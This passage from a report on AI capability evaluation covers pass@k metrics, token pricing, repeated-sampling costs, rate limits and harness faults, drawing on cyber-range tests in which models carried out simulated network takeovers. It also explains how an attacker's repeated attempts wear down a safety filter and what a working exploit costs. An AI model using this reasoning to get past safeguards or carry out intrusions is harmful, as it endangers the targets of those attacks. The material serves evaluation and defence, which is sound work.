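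The judge is also a weak point. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. On Qwen2.5 models, CoT-Pass@k scores were on average 19.7 points below ordinary pass@k, but on a newer generation the difference was only 4.1 points. The trained model may still reason better, but approval from a judge that misses such errors is poor evidence that it does.

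By 2026, the debate had shifted to which problems a model gains and loses during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. In experiments with one model family and two maths benchmarks, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traced the losses to problems that the base model rarely solved.

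*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) mathematically analyses a model that chooses among strategies it uses on many problems. Suppose strategy A solves nine problems in ten and only strategy B solves the tenth. A model that chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 74% and a pass@10 of 99%. If training changes those shares to 99% and 1%, pass@1 rises to 89% and pass@10 falls to 91%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder for the model. If the hardest problems are among those that become harder, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model in pass@k at large k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve everything at once.

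Only testing can show which of these conditions holds for a commercial model, and most of the experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The narrow claim, that standard RLVR often raises pass@1 while somewhat reducing coverage at large k, has held up well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports it, finding that training changed the answers a model tends to give but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The broader claim, that RLVR cannot add any ability, looks too strong given the problems that became solvable during training.

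### Measures that ask for more than one success

Pass@k gives full credit for a single success, so it cannot show whether a model is dependable. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is p^k. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. With c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), so 180 successes in 200 attempts give 34% for k = 10.

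Another option is to set a minimum success rate and count the tasks on which the model reaches it. The table compares these measures for two imaginary models. Model A has p = 50% on every task. Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half.

| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average p | How often does one attempt work? | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | How often does someone with ten tries get at least one success? | 99.9% | 50% |
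| All ten succeed | How often does the model get through ten tries without a failure? | 0.1% | 50% |
| Tasks with p of at least 90% | How many tasks can a user hand over with little checking? | 0% | 50% |

Model A is more useful to an attacker with a good verifier, and Model B is more useful to a business that wants to automate a fixed list of jobs. METR's time horizon also uses a minimum success rate, but it reports the length of task that a model can handle at that rate. For safeguards, the strict and lenient measures give the same information, because the chance that a filter stops all k attacks is 1 minus the attacker's pass@k.

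None of these measures accounts for how the model reached its answer, so guesses and exploits can raise all of them. The stricter ones are less affected, because a shortcut that works once in 200 attempts adds almost nothing to the chance of ten successes in a row.

An attacker needs a success rate of only about 0.3% per attempt to have a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. To show that a model reaches this rate at the usual 95% confidence level, an evaluator needs at least seven successes in 1,000 attempts. One success isn't enough, because a rate a hundred times lower would also fit that result.

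## What attempts cost, and how to divide a budget between longer and more attempts

A thousand attempts at a short maths question may cost a few hundred dollars, while the same number at a long cyber task can cost $10,000 or more, mostly because the model reads and writes more text in each attempt.

### How providers bill an attempt

Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for its most capable model, lists prices of $10 and $50.

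Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary, but they charge for it at the output price. If a model reasons for 19,500 tokens and then writes a 500-token answer, the attempt costs 40 cents at $20 per million tokens, and the visible answer accounts for one cent of that. Cost estimates based on the length of the answers can therefore be far too low.

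Both companies halve their prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. They also discount cached input, which is text the provider has stored after the model processed it, when a later request begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each re-read costs a twentieth of the normal price, or $0.20 per million tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, a re-read costs a tenth of the normal price.

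Caching lowers the cost of repeated sampling because every attempt at a task starts with the same prompt. With Opus 5.5, sending a 50,000-token prompt a thousand times costs $200 at the normal price, but about $10 if the provider reads it from the cache each time after the first.

Long prompts can cost more per token. When a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole request. Most of Anthropic's recent models cost the same per token at any prompt length, but its cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs five times as much when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

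### Why agents re-read their context

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent runs a command, the harness (the software around the model) has to resend the task, everything the model has written and the result of every command so far. The provider bills all of this as input each time.

If the first request contains s tokens, each step adds d tokens, and the agent takes m steps, then:

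total input = m × s + d × m × (m − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps can use almost four times as many tokens.

For example, suppose an agent starts with 6,000 tokens and runs for 100 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of results, so d is 2,000. The finished conversation is about 206,000 tokens long, but the provider bills 10.5 million tokens of input. The table gives the cost with Opus 5.5.

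| Part of the bill | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read for the first time | 204,000 | $0.82 | $1.02 |
| Input re-read | 10.3 million | $41.18 | $2.06 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 10.5 million | $43.00 | $4.08 |

Caching cuts the cost of this run by about 90%, but the cache expires if a command takes longer than five minutes. The harness then has to store the whole conversation again, which costs about a dollar near the end of the run. Anthropic will keep text for an hour instead, at twice the normal input price.

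The batch discount is much less useful for agents, since each step depends on the previous step's result and would have to wait for its own batch. Anthropic doesn't offer the discount for agents it hosts.

### The price of a hundred thousand attempts

An evaluator who wants 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks needs 100,000 attempts. If each attempt produces 20,000 output tokens, the total is 2 billion tokens. At $20 per million, these cost $40,000, compared with $40 for one attempt at each task. Prompts of 1,000 tokens would add only about $400 to the $40,000.

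| Model | Output price per million tokens | 2 billion output tokens | With batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $1,000 | $500 |

A government institute could afford these sums, but many university groups could not, and the account's rate limit may spread the work over days. Ruling out rare successes costs far more. Showing that pass@1000 is at most 5% on a single task takes 58,404 consecutive failures, which would cost about $23,000 at 40 cents per attempt, or $2.3 million for all 100 tasks.

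Testing agents raises these costs at least tenfold. With the 100-step agent above, 100,000 attempts would use more than a trillion tokens and cost about $408,000 with caching, or $4.3 million without it. With caching, a $40,000 budget would cover about 98 attempts per task instead of 1,000.

Real cyber tests have cost similar amounts. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security firm Irregular, which took part in the same study, let agents take up to 1,000 turns. Its average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few. At $10 a run, 100,000 attempts would cost $1 million. UK AISI says the cost of a single run should stay manageable, and the expense comes from needing many tasks and several runs of each.

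### Expected cost per success

A success rate says little about how practical an attack or a piece of work would be unless the reader also knows the price of an attempt. Irregular proposed combining the two as the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For a task with a per-attempt success probability of p, the expected value is:

expected cost per success = average cost of one attempt / p

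With p at 1%, a user needs a hundred attempts per success on average.

| What one attempt involves | Cost of one attempt | Expected cost per success at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 output tokens at $20 per million | $0.40 | $40 |
| The 100-step agent with caching | $4.08 | $408 |
| UK AISI's average run | $10 | $1,000 |
| The same 20,000 tokens plus an hour of an expert's time at $100 | $100.40 | $10,040 |
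| A long attempt at a maths problem | $300 | $30,000 |

Almost anyone who wants a working exploit can pay $40 for it. Few individuals could pay $30,000, although a company or a criminal group might if the exploit were worth more than that. In the row with the expert, a person has to check every attempt, and checking costs 250 times as much as generating the answer, so cheap tokens hardly reduce the total cost.

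The expected cost is an average, so a user may spend more or less. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, half of users would succeed within 69 attempts, but a 95% chance of success requires 299. At 40 cents an attempt, a user would need about $120 for that chance, although the average cost of a success is $40.

If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can only put a lower limit on the cost of a success. After n failures, the upper limit on the success rate p is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of the money already spent. If an evaluator spends $3,000 on a task without success, a success probably costs at least $1,000, which an attacker may easily be able to afford.

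If the evaluator selects the solved tasks afterwards, the cost per success must also include failed attempts on other tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that the company claimed each solution took less than $2,000 of tokens. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the model had also failed on other major problems, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost. If the model had tried a hundred problems at $2,000 each and solved only these ten, the cost per success would be $20,000.

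### One long attempt or many short ones

A total of 100 million tokens pays for one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 10 million. Let p(T) be the chance that an attempt with a token budget of T succeeds. A total of N tokens pays for N/T attempts, if each uses its whole budget, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p(T))^(N/T)

Doubling the length of an attempt is better than making a second one if it raises the success probability from p to more than 2p − p², the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. At p = 10%, the longer attempt has to succeed more than 19% of the time.

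One long attempt is better than several short ones when progress builds up over the run. An agent breaking into a network may need to find a password, use it to reach another computer and search that one for the next password. If a run stops halfway, the next run has to start from the beginning. Success on UK AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" took at least 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million might have succeeded.

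More attempts work better than longer ones when an early choice decides the outcome. An agent that misreads the task or settles on the wrong approach may use the rest of its budget on work that cannot succeed, while a new attempt lets it choose again. If each stretch of work is equally likely to produce a solution, regardless of what came before, it doesn't matter how the budget is divided.

A benchmark average can hide whether more attempts would solve more tasks. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also be enough for 25 of the shorter attempts. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, those 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if it always solved one task in twenty on the short budget and never solved the others, it would still solve only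 5% however often it tried. Evaluators need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

Long runs also show what would have happened with a smaller budget. An attempt that succeeds after 24 million tokens would have failed with a cap of 20 million and succeeded with a cap of 30 million, so an evaluator can calculate the cost per success at many caps from one set of long runs. The next table does this for ten imaginary runs, each capped at 100 million tokens. Three succeed, after 20, 24 and 30 million tokens, and seven use the whole budget without succeeding. The price is 40 cents per million tokens, close to that of the cached agent above.

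| Cap per run | Successes | Tokens used in all ten runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 100 million | No successes |
| 20 million | 1 | 200 million | $80 |
| 24 million | 2 | 236 million | $47 |
| 30 million | 3 | 284 million | $38 |
| 100 million | 3 | 774 million | $103 |

UK AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in their data on difficult challenges. As the cap rose, the cost per success fell to a minimum, then climbed as more of the money went into runs that had already gone wrong. UK AISI suggests using this minimum to choose a budget. When p is small, the cap with the lowest cost per success is also roughly the one that gives the best chance of at least one success for a fixed total budget. With only three successes, though, the apparent best cap could easily shift if the evaluator repeated the test.

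Using long runs to estimate how an agent would perform on a smaller budget also assumes that the smaller budget wouldn't change its behavior. Some harnesses tell the model how much of its budget remains, and the model may take more risks or submit earlier when little is left.

### Where longer attempts help

UK AISI and Irregular tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. UK AISI's harness compressed older parts of the conversation so the agents could keep working after filling the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. UK AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the set, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 40% to 60% takes 16 times as many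 tokens.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. According to the institute, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and very little when it gets no useful feedback.

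Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any model used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would take. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities. On UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

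Some evidence suggests that the gains run out. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared models from several release periods. It found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period, although that number grew over time. UK AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks. These findings are compatible with UK AISI's own results if its largest budgets were still below the plateau for cyber tasks.

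Additional attempts can also stop producing new solutions. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 32 runs of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, on a set of hard mathematical problems. Epoch AI concluded that another hundred attempts would not have solved many more of them. That conclusion concerned GPT-5, and a later model can have a higher chance of solving the same problems on each attempt.

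In practice, evaluators usually compromise between longer and more attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four attempts per problem, each with up to a million output tokens, for a set of unsolved mathematical problems that Epoch launched in July 2026. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the output would cost up to $200 per problem. Four attempts are usually enough to notice a solution that the model finds half the time, but they would miss one that it finds 5% of the time in about four cases out of five.

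### Ten runs on a simulated network

UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, show why long attempts are necessary and how few of them evaluators make. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in UK AISI's range tests by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the models' true limit is unknown. The gain was modest for a tenfold increase in tokens, but ten shorter runs could not simply have replaced the long one, because steps completed in separate runs don't add up to a finished attack.

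UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first complete attacks on "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens each, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. For several older models, UK AISI had divided its budget differently, with 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

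In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 runs.

| Result | Measured success rate | 95% interval for p |
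|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 runs | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 runs | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 runs | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the April and May versions overlap widely. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes on "The Last Ones" about 37% of the time by chance. The rise from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

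The three successes in April showed that the model could carry out the whole attack, but not how often it would. If p is 7%, the bottom of the interval, another evaluator making ten runs would see no complete attack about half the time.

Measuring a 30% success rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 runs, which could use up to 32 billion tokens at 100 million per run. With Opus 5.5, 100 million input tokens cost $20 if all are cached and $400 if none are, so 320 full-length runs would cost between $6,400 and $128,000, excluding output tokens.

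### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of tokens and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that a program could check the proof.

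Of the five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It settled two conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

That estimate should be read with caution. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software priced the tokens at the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and cheaper model. At the prices OpenAI later published, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI then excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The paper puts the whole run at roughly $20,000, but the 65 failures alone come to more than $35,000 at the corrected cost. With that correction and the excluded solution counted, the run produced three solutions at about $12,000 each, which is close to the published estimate.

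Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
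| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The total came to more than $220,000. Twelve of the 14 solutions were to problems the original run had already solved, counting problem 1. The extra attempts added only problems 548 and 571, at more than $90,000 each. This fits the pattern in which easy tasks are solved early and further attempts solve fewer new ones.

A single average cost per success can also mislead. Problem 74 cost about $160 per solution. On 56 of the unsolved problems, the model completed 172 attempts, two to five on each, and none succeeded. Three failures on a problem rule out only a success rate above 63% per attempt, so the model may well be able to solve some of these problems. Epoch AI changed the length of runs, the number of runs and the agent together, so the extra attempts can't show whether longer runs or more runs led to the new solutions. However, four of the 14 solutions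 cost more than $300, and a strict cap would have missed them.

Epoch AI ran the extra attempts itself, as its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and its results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), show. Neither those pages nor the paper identifies who paid. Epoch AI calculated the costs from token counts at standard prices, so the $220,000 is the list price of the tokens and may differ from what anyone was charged for a model that was not yet on sale.

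By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. At least twelve of the problems that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's attempts were therefore solvable.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive evaluations

Token prices have fallen sharply within some product lines. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. The price of re-reading cached text fell proportionally more, from $1.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. The 100-step agent that costs $4.08 with Opus 5.5 would cost about $23 with Opus 4.1.

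Prices at the top of the market have not fallen in the same way. OpenAI lists GPT-5.3 at $1.75 and $14, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1 and charges $8 and $40 for its successor, Fable 5.2. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities usually need the most capable model available, so they benefit less from cheap models than ordinary customers do.

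Meanwhile, tests have come to use more tokens. UK AISI still caps some cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it allows 50 million for its hardest narrow tasks and 100 million for its cyber ranges. In an Epoch AI test that asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a run with Opus 5.5 that is 20 times as long costs about three and a half times as much as the shorter run did with Opus 4.1.

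A rough calculation suggests that this pressure will continue. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Given its finding on how token use rises with the time a task takes a human, testing models on tasks at the limit of their ability would take three and a half to six times as many tokens each year. Token prices would have to fall at the same pace to keep the cost of a run constant. Opus prices fell by a factor of 3.75 over about a year, which is near the bottom of that range.

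To spend less, UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops helping a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until such methods are reliable, a sensible approach is to start with a few long runs, see when successes occur, and then spend the rest of the money on repeated runs, each capped beyond that point.

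Cheaper tokens help attackers as well, and attackers don't need the newest model. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones", at a small fraction of the cost of closed models. An attack that was too expensive when an evaluator tested the first model capable of it may become affordable within months, even if the success rate doesn't change.

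## Rate limits and short testing windows

Even an evaluator who can pay for 100,000 attempts may be unable to make them within the provider's rate limit before access ends.

### How a rate limit works

Providers limit both requests and tokens, by the minute and sometimes by the day. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, an account has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first. An account limited to 20 requests a minute must therefore stop after 20 very short ones, however many tokens remain. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so two teams at one institute may have to share them. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 also share a single allowance, so an evaluator who compares them side by side gets about half as many attempts with each.

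Anthropic refills the allowance continuously. Each request uses some of it, and more flows in at a steady rate until the allowance is full again:

allowance now = the smaller of (full allowance) and (allowance after the last request + refill rate × time since then)

With a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the allowance refills by about 1,667 tokens a second until it is full. An evaluator whose account sits idle overnight therefore can't use the missed tokens in the morning. Anthropic also warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a burst of 60 could exceed the limit. Daily quotas instead reset at a fixed hour, which is midnight Pacific time for Gemini models, according to Google's *Rate limits*.

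When a request exceeds a limit, the provider returns error 429, the standard web code for too many requests, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises developers to wait at least that long and to add a small random delay, so that parallel runs don't all retry at the same moment. If the provider gives no waiting time, the delay should grow after each refusal. Resending immediately uses up more of the limit, because OpenAI also counts refused requests.

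An account can also get errors while within its limits. OpenAI refuses requests when traffic grows too quickly, and suggests that accounts sending more than a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes more than two hours.

The companies also count tokens differently. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output, counts only the output the model writes, and ignores input read from its cache. OpenAI has one token limit. For each request, it counts the larger of the maximum reply length the customer set and an estimate based on the length of the request. An evaluator who sets the maximum reply length for GPT-6 Astra to the highest possible value, 128,000 tokens, uses that much of the limit even if the model writes only 20,000.

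Batch jobs wait in a separate queue and don't use up the ordinary allowance. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the queue holds 200,000 requests and a single batch can contain 100,000, so a thousand attempts at each of a hundred tasks would fit in one batch. OpenAI instead limits the input tokens in the queue, allowing 3 million for Astra on its lowest paid tier, or 3,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

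### From tokens per minute to attempts per task

If an evaluator has access for a fixed time and divides the attempts equally between the tasks, then:

attempts per task = tokens per minute × minutes of access ÷ (tokens per attempt × number of tasks)

Suppose the limit is 80,000 output tokens a minute, access lasts one week, and each attempt at each of 100 tasks takes 20,000 tokens. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the evaluator can generate about 806 million tokens. One attempt at every task uses 2 million tokens, so the evaluator can make 403 attempts per task. Making 1,000 attempts per task would take 25,000 minutes, or just over 17 days.

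The evaluator will reach 403 attempts per task only if the account runs at full speed day and night and every attempt is usable. In practice, someone first has to connect the test software to an unfamiliar model, find out why the first results look odd, and fix the grader. If this takes two days, 288 attempts per task remain. If a fault then spoils one attempt in five, only 230 are usable. If all 230 fail, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1.3%, compared with 0.74% after 403 failures.

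A bug does more damage when it is found late. An evaluator who notices on the sixth day that the grader has rejected correct answers can regrade the saved outputs. But if the prompt left out a file that the model needed, the attempts are worthless, and one day is enough for only 58 new ones per task. So it makes sense to run a few attempts at every task and read them before starting the main test, even though this leaves some of the rate limit unused.

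Long attempts must also start early enough to finish within the testing window. Epoch AI allowed up to 72 hours of working time per attempt on its Erdős problems. In a one-week window, an attempt of that length has to start by the end of the fourth day. An evaluator who discovers a fault after that doesn't have time to repeat the attempt in full.

### Published limits and spending caps

Providers sort customers into tiers and move them up as they spend more or build up a record of use. The next table applies the formula to published limits, again with 100 tasks and 20,000 output tokens per attempt. The Astra figures apply when the evaluator has set the maximum reply to 20,000 tokens. The last column shows how many attempts the provider's monthly spending cap would cover at standard prices, excluding the small cost of the prompts.

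| Model and tier | Tokens per minute | Attempts per task in a week | Monthly spending cap | Attempts per task within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 100,000 output | 504 | $500 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 800,000 output | 4,032 | $200,000 | 2,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 400,000 output | 2,016 | $500 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Scale | 2 million output | 10,080 | $200,000 | 5,000 |
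| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 1 million | 5,040 | $500 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 4 million | 20,160 | $5,000 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 40 million | 201,600 | $200,000 | 2,000 |

In every row, the spending cap allows fewer attempts than a week at full speed would. On the Start tier, testing Fable 5.2 at full speed would reach the cap in about two hours. Even on OpenAI's highest tier, testing Astra at full speed would use up $200,000 in 100 minutes. Once an account reaches Anthropic's cap, it has to wait until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit.

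Rate limits matter less when an account can move to a higher tier easily. OpenAI moves customers to its highest tier once they have bought $500 of credit in total, so a university group with a large enough grant can get there quickly. Google's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first one, so a group that opens an account for a one-week test can't reach it in time. Google may also limit spending over any ten minutes to $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier. It doesn't guarantee the published capacity or promise to grant requests for more.

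Per-minute limits are therefore a smaller obstacle than they used to be for models sold to the public. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 tokens a minute, enough for about 150 attempts per task in the example week. OpenAI later raised this to 500,000. We can infer little from these tiers about limits on unreleased models, because the developer and the evaluator agree on a quota for those. However, Google states that its limits are stricter for experimental and preview models.

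### How limits break agent runs

If a provider rejects a short question because of a rate limit, the software resends it later and nothing is lost. But an agent may send hundreds of requests in a single attempt at a task, and each depends on the result of the one before.

The rules for counting tokens affect agents most. The 100-step agent in the earlier cost example read 10.5 million tokens of input, 10.3 million of them from the cache. On the Start tier, an account using Fable 5.2 could complete about two such runs a minute on average, because cached text doesn't count toward the input limit. If it did, one run would use up 21 minutes of the allowance. OpenAI's estimate depends on the length of the request, including cached text, so the same run would take more than ten minutes of Astra's allowance on the Build tier.

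Waiting can also use up more of the allowance, because conversations have to be stored again after Anthropic's cache expires, and storing them counts towards the limit. If 50 agents, each with a conversation of 200,000 tokens, had to pause until the cache expired, the last agent would wait 20 minutes to continue at a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute.

Several ordinary faults can make such an interruption look like a failure by the model:

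- The harness doesn't retry. It ends the run at the first refused request, and the grader finds no answer.
- The harness waits, but the task doesn't. A login session expires, a connection closes, or the run reaches its own time limit. METR's example of an agent stuck in a queue for a busy model was a failure of this kind.
- An error arrives after the model has started its reply, and the harness treats the half-finished text as the final answer. OpenAI advises against automatically resending a request once the software has used part of the reply. An agent that did so might run the same command twice.
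- Two layers of software both retry. If the harness tries six times and the library beneath it tries three times on each occasion, one blocked step produces 18 requests, all of which may count towards the limit.
- The account has reached its monthly spending cap. Anthropic uses error 429 for this as well, but without a waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes.

Failed requests disrupt long runs most. If each request has a probability e of failing permanently, the probability that a run of m requests finishes without interruption is (1 − e)^m. When e is 0.2%, a run of 100 requests finishes uninterrupted 82% of the time, and a run of 1,000 only 14%. The hardest tasks usually need the longest runs, so failed requests can hide the abilities that evaluators of dangerous capabilities most want to find.

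### Finding and removing false failures

The harness should record every error code, every wait and the reason each reply ended, so that the evaluator can find these failures. The evaluator can then mark interrupted runs by a fixed rule, without looking at whether they succeeded. Someone who inspects only the failed runs will excuse some of them but miss successful runs that were also interrupted. The evaluator can also include a few tasks that the model almost always solves. If the model starts to fail them when more agents run in parallel, the rate limit is a likely cause.

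Removing the interrupted runs is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent would succeed in 10% of runs if none were interrupted, and that it makes 1,000 requests when it succeeds but gives up after 100 when it fails. Each request again has a 0.2% chance of failing permanently.

| What the evaluator does with interrupted runs | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 1.4% |
| Discards them or replaces them with new runs | 1.8% |
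| Continues each one from the point of interruption | 10% |

New runs barely help, because the fault again interrupts the long, successful runs and lets most of the short failures finish. The harness should save the conversation and the state of the agent's computer after each step, so that it can resume an interrupted run. It should also pause the run's clock while waiting for the provider. If the window closes before the evaluator can repair the runs, an honest report would give a range. In this example, a quarter of the runs never finished, so the success rate is 1.4% if they all count as failures and 26% if they all count as successes.

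### What the evidence for these obstacles amounts to

Charnock and colleagues make the claim about statistical significance in half a sentence, without data or a source. It concerns evaluators who get no access before release and have to test the public product. The claim is doubtful for short questions, since even the example week at 80,000 tokens a minute allows 40,000 attempts, which is plenty for an average score. It is more convincing for rare successes and long agent runs. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, if cached text counts toward it, the 320 full-length runs needed for a precise success rate on UK AISI's simulated networks would take 22 days.

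Their argument about time is better supported. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools and public benchmarks, but usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs. They cite METR and UK AISI, which have tested models under such conditions. They also report that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had a week or less, while under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

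In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) review outside testing up to December 2025 and describe a wider set of obstacles. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Companies often updated their systems without giving outside testers access to assess the new version. Evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which makes it awkward to complain about a low quota.

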